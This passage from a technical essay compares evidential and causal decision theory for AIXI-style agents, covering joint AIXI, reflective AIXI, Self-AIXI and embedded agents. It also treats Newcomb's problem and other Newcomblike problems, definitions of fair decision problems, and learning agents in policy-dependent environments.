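Everitt and colleagues formalised both ways of treating an action, for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Their model has a hidden state *s*, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both its action *a* and its percept *e*. The agent starts with beliefs about all three, including its own action. EDT and CDT then calculate the probability of a percept differently:

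$$\text{EDT:}\quad P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The notation *do*(*a*), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means setting the action from outside, so that nothing in the model influences it. The two formulas differ only in the last factor, because EDT updates its beliefs about the hidden state on the action and CDT does not.

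In their version of Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full or empty, and the two are equally likely. The agent one-boxes with 99% probability if the box is full and two-boxes with 99% probability if it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing, so EDT gives the same values as the commenter's calculation. For CDT, the box is 50% likely to be full either way, so the values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

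AIXI's formula has the causal form if we treat the identity of the true program as the hidden state.

But the causal answer depends on what the modeller counts as hidden. Everitt and colleagues show that any model can be rewritten with a single hidden state while keeping the same probabilities for actions and percepts. This doesn't affect EDT, but it makes CDT agree with EDT about the next percept. In Newcomb's problem, the box's contents would change from an unknown fact to a chance event whose odds depend on the action: 99% full after one-boxing and 1% full after two-boxing. The rewritten model is an action-reading program with a 1% error rate, and a CDT agent who believed it would one-box. Everitt and colleagues leave open which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. AIXI's prior settles this by giving some weight both to programs in which the contents are an unknown fact and to programs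 in which they depend on the action.

When an agent acts more than once, evidential decision theory has to specify whether the agent's later plans count as evidence when it evaluates its next action. Action-evidential decision theory conditions only on the next action, while policy-evidential decision theory conditions on everything the agent plans to do for the rest of its life. CDT does not require this distinction because interventions carry no evidence, so intervening on later actions as well does not change the probability of the next percept.

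To compare the theories, Everitt and colleagues let the agent look into the opaque box before choosing. With a 1% error rate, four of the possible plans have these values:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
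| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so even a follower of EDT takes both boxes. The plan to look and then take one box has a high policy-evidential value because the plan is evidence that the box is full. But the agent would abandon the plan on seeing the million, so the theory rules it out as time-inconsistent. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free. A follower of CDT is indifferent to looking.

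In another variation, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it a further $2,000 if it two-boxes. A CDT agent signs if Omega has not yet made its prediction. The contract makes one-boxing $1,000 better whatever the box holds, so Omega will predict one-boxing, and the agent expects to end up with $700,000 instead of $501,000. Evidential agents refuse, since they expect to one-box anyway and get $990,000.

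The two evidential theories recommend different actions in an example with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected, and if infected it loses 10 units of utility unless it pays a doctor 4 units for a cure. If it skips the doctor, it may meet a kitten, and petting the kitten would be evidence of infection. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays for the cure. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that it is healthy. It values skipping the doctor at about −3.5, so it doesn't go. Everitt and colleagues explain that the first agent updates on its next action, while the second updates on "the kind of agent I am".

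They judge decision theories by whether the agent ends up with the most utility. By that standard, CDT loses in Newcomb's problem, and both evidential theories lose in the simplest parasite story, where agents following them decline to pet a kitten although petting it is harmless. They also point out that their causal models leave out the logical link between an agent's choice and the choice of another agent running the same source code.

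### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter later defined joint AIXI, an agent much like the one the commenter had in mind. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had generated both, and then plans to maximize expected reward.

Each hypothesis ν*ᵢ* assigns a probability to every possible history *h* followed by an action *a*. If the hypothesis has a prior weight *wᵢ*, its weight when joint AIXI considers the action *a* is

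$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}$$

Hypotheses that assigned the action a higher probability gain weight relative to those that assigned it a lower one. Joint AIXI then uses the new weights to predict the percept. Wyeth and Hutter describe this procedure as a kind of sequential action-evidential decision theory.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, the agent takes one box with 99% probability and the opaque box is full. Under hypothesis B, the agent takes both boxes with 99% probability and the opaque box is empty. Given the history so far, A has 10% of the weight and B has 90%.

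| Agent | Action considered | Weight of A | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIXI | One box | 10% | $100,000 |
| Standard AIXI | Both boxes | 10% | $101,000 |
| Joint AIXI | One box | 91.7% | $916,667 |
| Joint AIXI | Both boxes | 0.11% | $2,121 |

Joint AIXI one-boxes, even though the boxes' contents are fixed under both hypotheses. Considering one-boxing raises the weight of A from 0.10 to 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.92, because one-boxing is expected under A and would be a rare error under B.

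In this example, joint AIXI could also go back to two-boxing. If the odds in favour of B rise above about 99,000 to 1, even one-boxing no longer makes A likely enough. The agent would regard its own one-boxing as a slip by a two-boxer whose box is empty, so it takes both boxes. It also takes both if the odds in favour of A rise above about 99,000 to 1, because it is then sure that the box is full whatever it does. Its action is useful evidence only while it is somewhat unsure what it will do. The exact odds depend on the 1% chance of a slip. If A and B allowed no slips, considering an action would rule out one of them, and any weight for A above zero would be enough for one-boxing.

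Joint AIXI also learns more than standard AIXI does from Omega's games with other players. In the example where AIXI watches Omega play with 1,000 others, an action-reading program had to treat AIXI's own box as an exception. A joint program generates the action itself, so it can compute the action early, derive Omega's forecast from the same facts, and print the action when its turn comes. A single rule then covers all 1,001 games, so Omega's record with others becomes evidence about the box in front of joint AIXI. This is an inference from the definition. However, joint AIXI's own behaviour is too complex for any hypothesis in its class to describe exactly, so even the best hypotheses only approximate the link between its choice and the forecast.

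Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that lies between the two agents. As in joint AIXI, each hypothesis covers both actions and percepts and conditions on the action when it predicts a percept. But a hypothesis's weight is updated only on how well it predicts percepts, not actions. In their view, this mixture seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT, but to update those weights by CDT's standards.

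In the same example, hypotheses A and B keep their weights of 10% and 90% whichever action the agent considers, so together they make two-boxing worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. We can then add a hypothesis C, under which a fair coin toss decides whether the world follows A or B. C itself contains the correlation, and under C alone one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent therefore one-boxes if C has more than 1/980 of the weight, which is also the threshold for an action-reading Omega that is right 99% of the time.

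C may not need many extra bits, because A and B can share most of their code and C adds only a coin toss. Standard AIXI has an equivalent hypothesis, but its program needs extra bits for instructions to work out the odds given the action. An agent using the intermediate mixture could therefore one-box in cases where standard AIXI does not.

### Learning that the contents match the choice

Treating actions as data can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a very simple environment. In one example, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action just taken. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards falls to zero as the series grows.

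Standard AIXI cannot fail in this way. One of its environment programs copies the action, and that program assigns probability 1 to the correct rewards for any sequence of actions. The mixture therefore never assigns them a probability below a fixed positive number. In the joint mixture, by contrast, a hypothesis that predicts the rewards perfectly can still lose weight for predicting the actions badly.

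The troublesome sequence comes from an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. They used the predictor's forecasts to choose unconstrained bits that would mislead it. No ordinary program can generate such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because no program in joint AIXI's class can generate its actions either, but they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose actions that mislead it in this way.

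Repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect Omega has the same structure. If 1 stands for one-boxing and for a full box, and 0 for two-boxing and for an empty box, the bit for the box always equals the bit for the choice. Joint AIXI can treat its choice as evidence about the box, but it isn't guaranteed to learn that the two always match.

Normalising Solomonoff's mixture restores the guarantee. Some programs stop without printing anything more, so the probabilities the mixture gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Normalising scales them up to total exactly one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, however the agent chooses its actions, as long as the interaction never ends. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1. They leave open whether this extends to environments that involve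 chance, such as an Omega that is right 99% of the time.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) answers the question for a predictor that can consult a reflective oracle. This oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even when those programs consult the same oracle. This predictor learns both strict rules and rules with fixed odds, no matter how the rest of the sequence arises. The question remains open for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor.

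The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this hypothesis would use the rule "the contents match the choice" to predict the box, and the predictor's forecasts to predict the choice. Programs with the oracle can reproduce those forecasts, though ordinary programs cannot, so the hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class and has a fixed share of its weight. Both make the same predictions about choices, so the hypothesis can outperform the predictor only on the boxes, and its total advantage cannot exceed an amount set by the length of the rule. Kusum shows that the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 0.35 for each bit of the rule's description, plus a constant.

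But these guarantees cover only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. As with standard AIXI, an agent that always two-boxes may never learn what it would get by one-boxing.

### Agents that can represent themselves

Several variants of AIXI can consider hypotheses that contain the agent itself. In 2015, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and every environment program access to a reflective oracle. An environment can then contain another reflective AIXI, or an Omega that works out what reflective AIXI will do.

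This supplies the hypothesis that standard AIXI lacks, in which the agent's own decision procedure determines the forecast. Some commenters in 2014 blamed AIXI's two-boxing on the lack of that hypothesis, but reflective AIXI suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The agent's action is still an input to the environment, and only percepts change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. When the agent considers one-boxing, Omega's forecast stays the same, because Omega calculated it from the agent's policy and not from the action under consideration. Two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, so reflective AIXI should take both boxes while correctly understanding why the large one is empty.

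That conclusion about Newcomb's problem is an inference, but published results about games support it. According to *Reflective Oracles* (2015), machines with such an oracle can implement a version of CDT, which links them closely to Nash equilibria, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that agents using Thompson sampling over a class of environments built with reflective oracles converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

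The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this consequence. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so in a single game the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Reflective AIXI would defect against an exact copy of itself, even if it knew that the copy would make the same choice.

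Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, the agent keeps separate beliefs about the environment, which it updates on percepts, and about its own policy, which it updates on its actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow its self-model. Under some further assumptions, it comes to behave like AIXI.

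In a single Newcomb's problem, Self-AIXI might be almost certain that it will two-box, but that belief is part of its self-model and doesn't affect its beliefs about the box. It still compares its actions while holding the forecast fixed, so it two-boxes unless programs that read its action have enough weight.

An agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them can behave oddly. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of an agent that swims very well and wants to reach another island. Its best plan is to jump into the sea and swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in, and so never find out whether it would. An agent that planned its whole route would not have this doubt.

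Wyeth prefers an agent that has a single set of beliefs about actions and percepts, uses a reflective oracle, and conditions on its next action. One advantage is that the agent can learn what influences its own behaviour. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site might malfunction whenever it enters a room with high radiation. Standard AIXI would keep entering such rooms, because it plans its next actions and never predicts that it will fail to carry them out. An agent that treats its actions as data can learn that it malfunctions in these rooms and avoid them.

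Wyeth shows that, with reflective oracles, the probabilities that joint and separate beliefs give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. This is because Self-AIXI's class of environments then includes one that responds to each action exactly as the joint predictor would expect on learning of it. In Newcomb's problem, such an environment would work like an action-reading program, filling the box when the agent one-boxes. Self-AIXI could come to act like an evidential agent if it gave that environment enough weight. But the two agents could still choose differently in a single game, because the threshold for one-boxing is about a thousandth and a constant factor can easily move an agent across it.

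Wyeth expects that learning from its own actions will affect how an agent plays against copies of itself, but had not yet studied this in 2025. Another open question is what happens if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action. Its mixture never gives any finite history zero probability, so it can always condition on the other action. But its beliefs about that action may come entirely from unlikely hypotheses, as they did for joint AIXI when the odds passed 99,000 to 1.

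*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the most detailed theory of this kind. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Such an agent can consider any action when planning, whatever its self-model predicts. AIXI, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI hold the rest of the world fixed when they consider an action, but this agent changes the weights of its universes, including those that contain other agents. If the universes are deterministic, considering an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else, so the agent acts as if it were choosing which universe to live in.

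The paper rejects intervention, in Pearl's sense, as an alternative to conditioning for two reasons. Conditioning makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

Its main example is a prisoner's dilemma played once against an exact copy. An embedded agent that knows it is facing a copy expects both of them to make the same choice. With the payoffs above, it expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

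The agent also doesn't need to start with a special belief about copies. A universe with two copies of an agent is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because it needs only one agent program and an instruction to use it twice. If each program is 1,000 bits long, the description is nearly 1,000 bits shorter. The paper proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because universes containing similar agents are simpler to describe.

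An Omega that predicts by running a copy of the agent is very similar to the twin in this game. An embedded agent that knew how Omega worked would expect the copy's answer to match its own, and would one-box. This goes beyond the paper's own example but uses the same kind of reasoning.

The paper also proves that an embedded agent's predictions converge on the truth if its mixture gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. This does not guarantee one-boxing in repeated play, because an agent that always two-boxed would never test its beliefs about one-boxing. The paper therefore distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. Agents respond optimally to the true similarities between them in an embedded equilibrium, and to their beliefs about those similarities in a subjective embedded equilibrium. The general convergence theorem guarantees only an approximate version of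 the subjective kind.

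## Payoffs that depend on the act, the policy, the program or the type

The agents above differ in how they reason about Omega, but whether Omega penalises one of them for what it is depends on which facts about a player determine the payment. Let *a* be the player's action, π its policy, *p* the program that computes the policy, and *L* a label that is 1 for AIXI and 0 for every other player.

| Payoff | Function | Example |
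|---|---|---|
| Action-based | *R* = *f*(*a*) | A vending machine gives a drink to whoever inserts a coin |
| Policy-based | *R* = *f*(*a*, π) | Omega fills the box for whoever would take only that box |
| Program-based | *R* = *f*(*a*, *p*) | An examiner gives no marks for a right answer reached by the wrong method |
| Label-based | *R* = *f*(*a*, *L*) | A casino turns away everyone on a list |

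Action-based and policy-based payoffs are output-based, because agents that would make the same choices receive the same payoff. Program-based and label-based payoffs are type-based. A program-based payoff can differ between two programs that compute the same policy, and a label-based payoff can differ even between two copies of the same program.

Omega's payment in Newcomb's problem is policy-based. Let *h* be the history up to the choice, and let a square bracket equal 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

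$$R(a,\pi)=1{,}000{,}000\,[\pi(h)=\text{one box}]+1{,}000\,[a=\text{both boxes}]$$

The policy determines what is in the opaque box, and the action determines whether the player also gets the visible $1,000. Players normally follow their policy, so they leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. But if a player with a one-boxing policy slips and takes both boxes, she gets $1,001,000. She would have got only $1,000 if Omega had waited to see her action before filling the box.

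### The replacement test

We can test whether a payoff is type-based by replacing the agent with another that has the same policy and keeping everything else the same. If the payment changes, the payoff depends on the agent's program or label.

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a being that rewards only people whose brains run a particular algorithm, which is to describe the options in English and choose the one that comes last alphabetically. If the options are "both boxes" and "one box", a person running this algorithm takes one box. Someone who takes one box for any other reason gets no reward, so the payoff depends on the program. Yudkowsky also imagines a being that rewards people born with a particular gene, whatever they choose. In that case the payoff depends on the person's type.

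Game theorists have studied program-based payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) describes a program from Tennenholtz that cooperates if and only if its opponent has the same source code. Two copies of it cooperate and get $3 each, with the payoffs used above. If someone rewrites one copy so that it has different source code but still cooperates with exactly the same opponents, the original defects because the code no longer matches, and the rewritten program gets nothing.

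Other programs depend less on how their opponents' code is written. One that Slepnev described in 2010 cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) extends this idea to a class of programs whose behaviour follows from a logical formula. Their actions against one another depend only on the formulas, so rewriting a program's code makes no difference if its formula stays the same.

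AIXI has no program, because no computer can evaluate its formula, but the replacement test still applies. A table listing AIXI's action after every possible history in its finite lifetime exists mathematically, though nobody could compute it. An agent that looked up its actions in this table would have AIXI's policy without weighing any hypotheses. If Omega filled the box for this agent and left it empty for AIXI, it would be penalising AIXI for its method. In Newcomb's problem, Omega leaves the box empty for both.

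The label "is AIXI" could refer to the method or to the policy. If it refers to the policy, the table counts as AIXI too. The label would then also have to specify a UTM because, by Leike and Hutter's theorem, every policy is the policy of a finite-lived AIXI on some UTM. Otherwise, a penalty for having an AIXI policy would apply to every agent.

Even with the UTM specified, comparing whole policies can miss what most people would regard as a penalty for type. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty only for agents whose policy matches AIXI's after every possible history. An agent that takes both boxes but opens its chess games differently from AIXI then finds the million. Replacing AIXI with the table changes nothing, so the payoff passes the test, although Omega fills the box for one two-boxer and not for the other. To catch this case, the test should allow any replacement that matches AIXI's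 behaviour in the problem itself, even if it behaves differently elsewhere.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares include this restriction in their informal definition, which calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader pays $1 million to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem is therefore unfair, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. A problem in which the mind reader pays anyone who follows EDT is also unfair, because the payment depends on the agent's method.

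They concede that no decision theory is safe from such games. CDT does worse than FDT where someone punishes followers of CDT, but this is little evidence about which theory is better for making decisions. They would agree that a predictor would be unfair if it scanned a player's brain and punished him for following CDT. Newcomb's predictor, however, only forecasts whether the player will take one box.

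All four players believe they are facing the usual Omega. The scanning Omega leaves the box empty only for followers of CDT, and the alphabetical Omega fills it only for alphabetical choosers. Carl gets $1,000 from either predictor, so his payment doesn't show which one he faced. The table shows why the test needs a second player who makes the same choice as Carl.

| Player | Usual Omega | Scanning Omega | Alphabetical Omega |
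|---|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT, takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both out of habit | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Follows FDT, takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooses alphabetically, takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Only the usual Omega always pays the same amount to players who make the same choice. But if every two-boxer followed CDT, the usual Omega and the scanning Omega would make identical payments. We would have to know how Omega worked, or find a two-boxer who didn't follow CDT, to tell them apart.

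Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that agents may have no say in which decision procedure they implement, but that this doesn't mean they have no say in what they do. For a deterministic agent like AIXI, the procedure and the situation together determine the action, so this argument works only if there is some sense in which AIXI could have acted differently. The replacement test doesn't depend on that assumption, because it compares what different agents are paid.

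### A game that one agent always loses

Yudkowsky and Soares found a difficulty with their own definition. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl might win, as might Eve, who follows EDT.

The payoff depends only on behaviour. If the copy chooses the left-hand box, anyone who chooses left loses and anyone who chooses right wins, whether or not they reason like Fiona, so the game passes the replacement test. It is fair by the informal definition, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is intuitively unfair to Fiona.

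The copy game has the same payments as an ordinary game in which the left-hand box loses. Fiona would win the ordinary game by choosing right, but this would not help her in the copy game, because the copy would also have chosen right. The two games differ only in whether the losing action would change if Fiona's choice did, and a list of what each action pays does not include that information.

An output-based payoff therefore does not guarantee every agent a chance to win. Two agents that make the same choice get the same payoff, but someone can still decide which action loses with a particular agent in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game against a copy of Carl. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

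The Death in Damascus puzzle applies a similar rule to everyone. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. Anyone Death can predict loses, whatever decision theory they follow.

Newcomb's problem does not single anyone out either, and it also lets every predictable player win. Omega forecasts each player's own choice and fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, including AIXI on a UTM with the one-boxing dogma. So the copy game shows that the definition of fairness is incomplete, but it does not make Newcomb's problem unfair.

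### Attempts to repair the definition

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post, used this difficulty to challenge timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky presented in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). The post begins with a plainly unfair game called Discrimination, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the player runs TDT. It then describes two games in which TDT still does badly, even though the payment depends only on which boxes the player takes.

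In one game, Omega has simulated an agent running TDT in the same game and filled the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box. A player who runs TDT reasons that its choice and the simulation's must match, takes one box, and gets $1,000,000. Everyone else can work out that the simulated agent took one box, take both, and get $1,001,000. In the other game, Omega puts $1 million in whichever of ten boxes the simulated agent is least likely to choose, or in the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. TDT does best by choosing at random, which gives it a 10% chance of the prize. Anyone else can work out that the prize is in box 1 and take that box.

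One commenter thought that the simulation game was really a version of Discrimination. He imagined TDT-prime, which is identical to TDT except for some irrelevant difference that stops Omega from treating it as a duplicate. TDT-prime would take both boxes and win, which seems to show that Omega is responding to a label. Another commenter replied that what matters is whether TDT-prime regards the two programs as the same, not whether Omega does.

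The reply is right that the payoff is output-based. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a comment in their source code, and Omega simulates Alice and shows the player Alice's code. Alice can't tell whether she is the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob sees that his code is different, concludes that he isn't the simulation, and takes both. Bob gets more because he chooses differently, and he would get the same $1,000,000 as Alice if he took one box. But the two programs have different information when they choose. Several commenters thought that this was the real unfairness, and that Yudkowsky's standard failed to capture it.

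Programs that distinguish themselves in this way might also refuse to cooperate with near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma. The trick does not solve the problem for TDT as a whole, because Omega can simulate Bob next time, and each version of TDT does worse than the others in some game.

In a variation from the same debate, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, then fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. A simulated CDT agent takes both, so the box is full only when Omega simulates TDT. A TDT player takes one box and averages $500,000, while a CDT player takes both and averages $501,000. If TDT agents also took both, every player would get only $1,000. A TDT player therefore does as well as it can, but a CDT player does better because TDT agents take only one box. A commenter who recounted this game suggested classifying problems by whether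 the best an agent can do is the best anyone can do, instead of by whether they are fair.

Some theorists made fairness precise with provability logic, the logic of what a formal system of arithmetic can prove. They treat a decision problem as a formula that turns an agent's action into an outcome. The problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, and provably extensional if the logic can prove this. Newcomb's problem qualifies if Omega runs the player's program and acts on the result.

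This makes the replacement test exact, but it does not exclude the copy game. For any decision theory *T*, one can write an "evil" problem that computes what *T* does in that same problem. *T* and any agent that acts as it does get the second-best outcome, while every other agent gets the best. The problem is provably extensional, so no decision theory of this kind does as well as possible in every fair problem.

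Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, has a version in provability logic that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove will lead to one of them. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement that, once this version can use it in proofs, lets it get the best outcome available to any agent. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens this by showing that UDT does at least as well as a given rival if UDT's proof system can prove the rival's action and outcome.

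The evil problems do not contradict these results. Giving UDT an extra statement produces a different agent, but the evil problem for the old agent still compares players with the old agent, so the new one can choose differently and win, as TDT-prime does. The new agent also has an evil problem of its own. Some version of UDT can therefore master any given fair problem, though no single version masters all of them.

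These results no longer hold when Omega tries to prove what the player will do instead of running the program. Suppose one problem has a good outcome if there is a proof in arithmetic that the agent presses a button, and another if there is a proof that it doesn't. Always pressing succeeds in the first problem and never pressing succeeds in the second, but no agent in this logical framework succeeds in both. Two programs may also behave identically even though only one can be proved in arithmetic to behave that way. If Omega pays only for what it can prove, replacing one program with the other changes the payoff, which is therefore program-based.

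### Situations that never arise

A policy also covers situations that the agent never meets. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to what an agent would do as well as to what it does. An ordinary environment is a function of the history of actions and percepts, while an extended environment also takes the agent as an input and can simulate it. The paper's definition requires a computable extended environment to return the same percepts for every program that computes the same agent, so the definition includes the replacement test.

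One of their examples concerns an agent that always takes action *a*. Another agent does the same, except that it would take action *b* after a particular history in which it had already taken *b* once. Neither agent ever takes *b*, so that history never arises and they always behave identically. But an extended environment can determine at the start what each would do after that history, and give a reward of 1 to the agent that would take *a* and 0 to the other.

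Alexander and colleagues' "tempting button" game also rewards the agent for what it would do, but in a situation that it sometimes faces. Each turn, there is a 25% chance that the agent sees a button. If it does, it gains 1 point for pushing the button and loses 1 for not pushing. If there is no button, it loses 1 point if it would have pushed one and gains 1 if it would not. Always pushing therefore averages −0.5 points a turn, and never pushing averages +0.5. The researchers ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and their averages ranged from −0.50 to −0.24. The algorithms learned that pushing earns a point when there is a button, but not that their readiness to push loses them points when there isn't one.

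In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a condition that separates these two examples. Under this condition, an environment may not punish an agent for what it would do in situations that have zero probability. The tempting button meets the condition because a button often appears, while the environment whose payoffs depend on what the agent would do after an impossible history violates it.

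Kosoy's condition also rules out the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In that version, an accurate Omega leaves the box empty for AIXI, which loses because of what it would do if the box were full, a choice it never has to make. The same game would meet the condition if the box were sometimes full at random, however small the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares set a less restrictive standard and count the transparent game among those FDT handles correctly. Newcomb's original problem meets both standards, because the player actually makes the choice that Omega predicts.

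### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives policy-based payoffs a general mathematical form. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a learning problem, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, those probabilities can also depend on the agent's policy, which is how likely it is to choose each action in each state. In one of the paper's examples, drivers who know that a type of self-driving car rarely takes risks may cut in front of such a car more often, however it drives that day.

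For Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the probability that the player takes one box. The predictor knows *x* but not how the player's random choice will turn out, and fills the opaque box with probability *x*. Bell and colleagues use smaller prizes, but with the usual amounts the expected payoffs are

$$E[R\mid\text{one box}]=1{,}000{,}000\,x,\qquad E[R\mid\text{both boxes}]=1{,}000{,}000\,x+1{,}000$$

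Weighting these by *x* and 1 − *x* gives an average of 1,000 + 999,000*x* for the policy as a whole.

| Chance of one-boxing | Value of one box | Value of both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

For any given policy, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, but the policy that never takes both has the highest average payoff.

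Bell and colleagues studied learning agents that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Their main result is that if such an agent's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one available given that it has that policy. The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is always to take both boxes, so these agents can settle only on the policy with the lowest average payoff.

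The learner described earlier, which one-boxed by chance, found the million and kept one-boxing, faced an Omega that foresaw every choice, including the random ones. If Omega knows only the policy, a two-boxer who tries one box in 1% of rounds will find it full in only about 1% of those trials, and will keep estimating that taking both boxes pays more. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can describe the problem when the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. The payoff can then be written as a function of the action, with some chance added for the predictor's errors.

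Their result does not guarantee that a learner will settle on a policy. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but an agent may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, only an even mixture of staying and fleeing is ratifiable. A learner that usually takes the action with the higher estimated value never mixes evenly, so its policy never settles. In another problem, with three actions, even a learner that can mix more smoothly almost surely fails to settle, because it moves away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close.

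The main result does not apply to AIXI, which weighs hypotheses instead of keeping a running estimate for each action. If an agent does not explore forever, the result requires only that the actions it keeps taking all have equal value. An agent that consistently one-boxes meets this weaker requirement because it keeps taking only one action, and it never has to find out what taking both boxes would have paid.

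### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

AIXI's environment programs can represent only action-based payoffs, although they can take the whole history of actions into account. Under a program *q*, the reward in cycle *k* has the form

$$r_k=f_q(a_1,\ldots,a_k)$$

The function does not take a policy, a program or a label as input. An environment program can give AIXI a reputation by responding to its past actions, but it has no access to what AIXI would do after a different history. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it believes that it acts on its environment from the outside and that nothing in that environment can overwrite its policy.

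Omega's payment contains the term π(*h*), the choice that the player's policy prescribes. An environment program must replace this term with something else. A full-box program uses the constant "one box", an empty-box program uses the constant "both boxes", and an action-reading program uses AIXI's actual choice. AIXI always does what its policy prescribes, so an action-reading program correctly predicts every outcome that an accurate Omega produces. At least one kind of fixed-contents program also fits any single game. AIXI can therefore predict everything it sees without ever having the hypothesis that its policy determined what was in the box.

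An environment program could include an Omega that simulates a computable approximation to AIXI, but the simulation's result would not depend on AIXI's next action. An environment that contains AIXI itself is outside AIXI's hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that the usual guarantees for AIXI then no longer apply, since they assume that the true environment is in that class.

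Kosoy makes a similar point about standard reinforcement learning, where "it will predict what I do" is not a legitimate hypothesis. Kosoy's own framework, infra-Bayesianism, avoids this problem by having the agent plan for the worst case. The agent leaves open what Omega will predict, but assumes that a false prediction would bring infinite reward. The worst case is then always one in which the prediction comes true, so the agent takes one box. AIXI can't use this method because it averages over its hypotheses instead of planning for the worst one.

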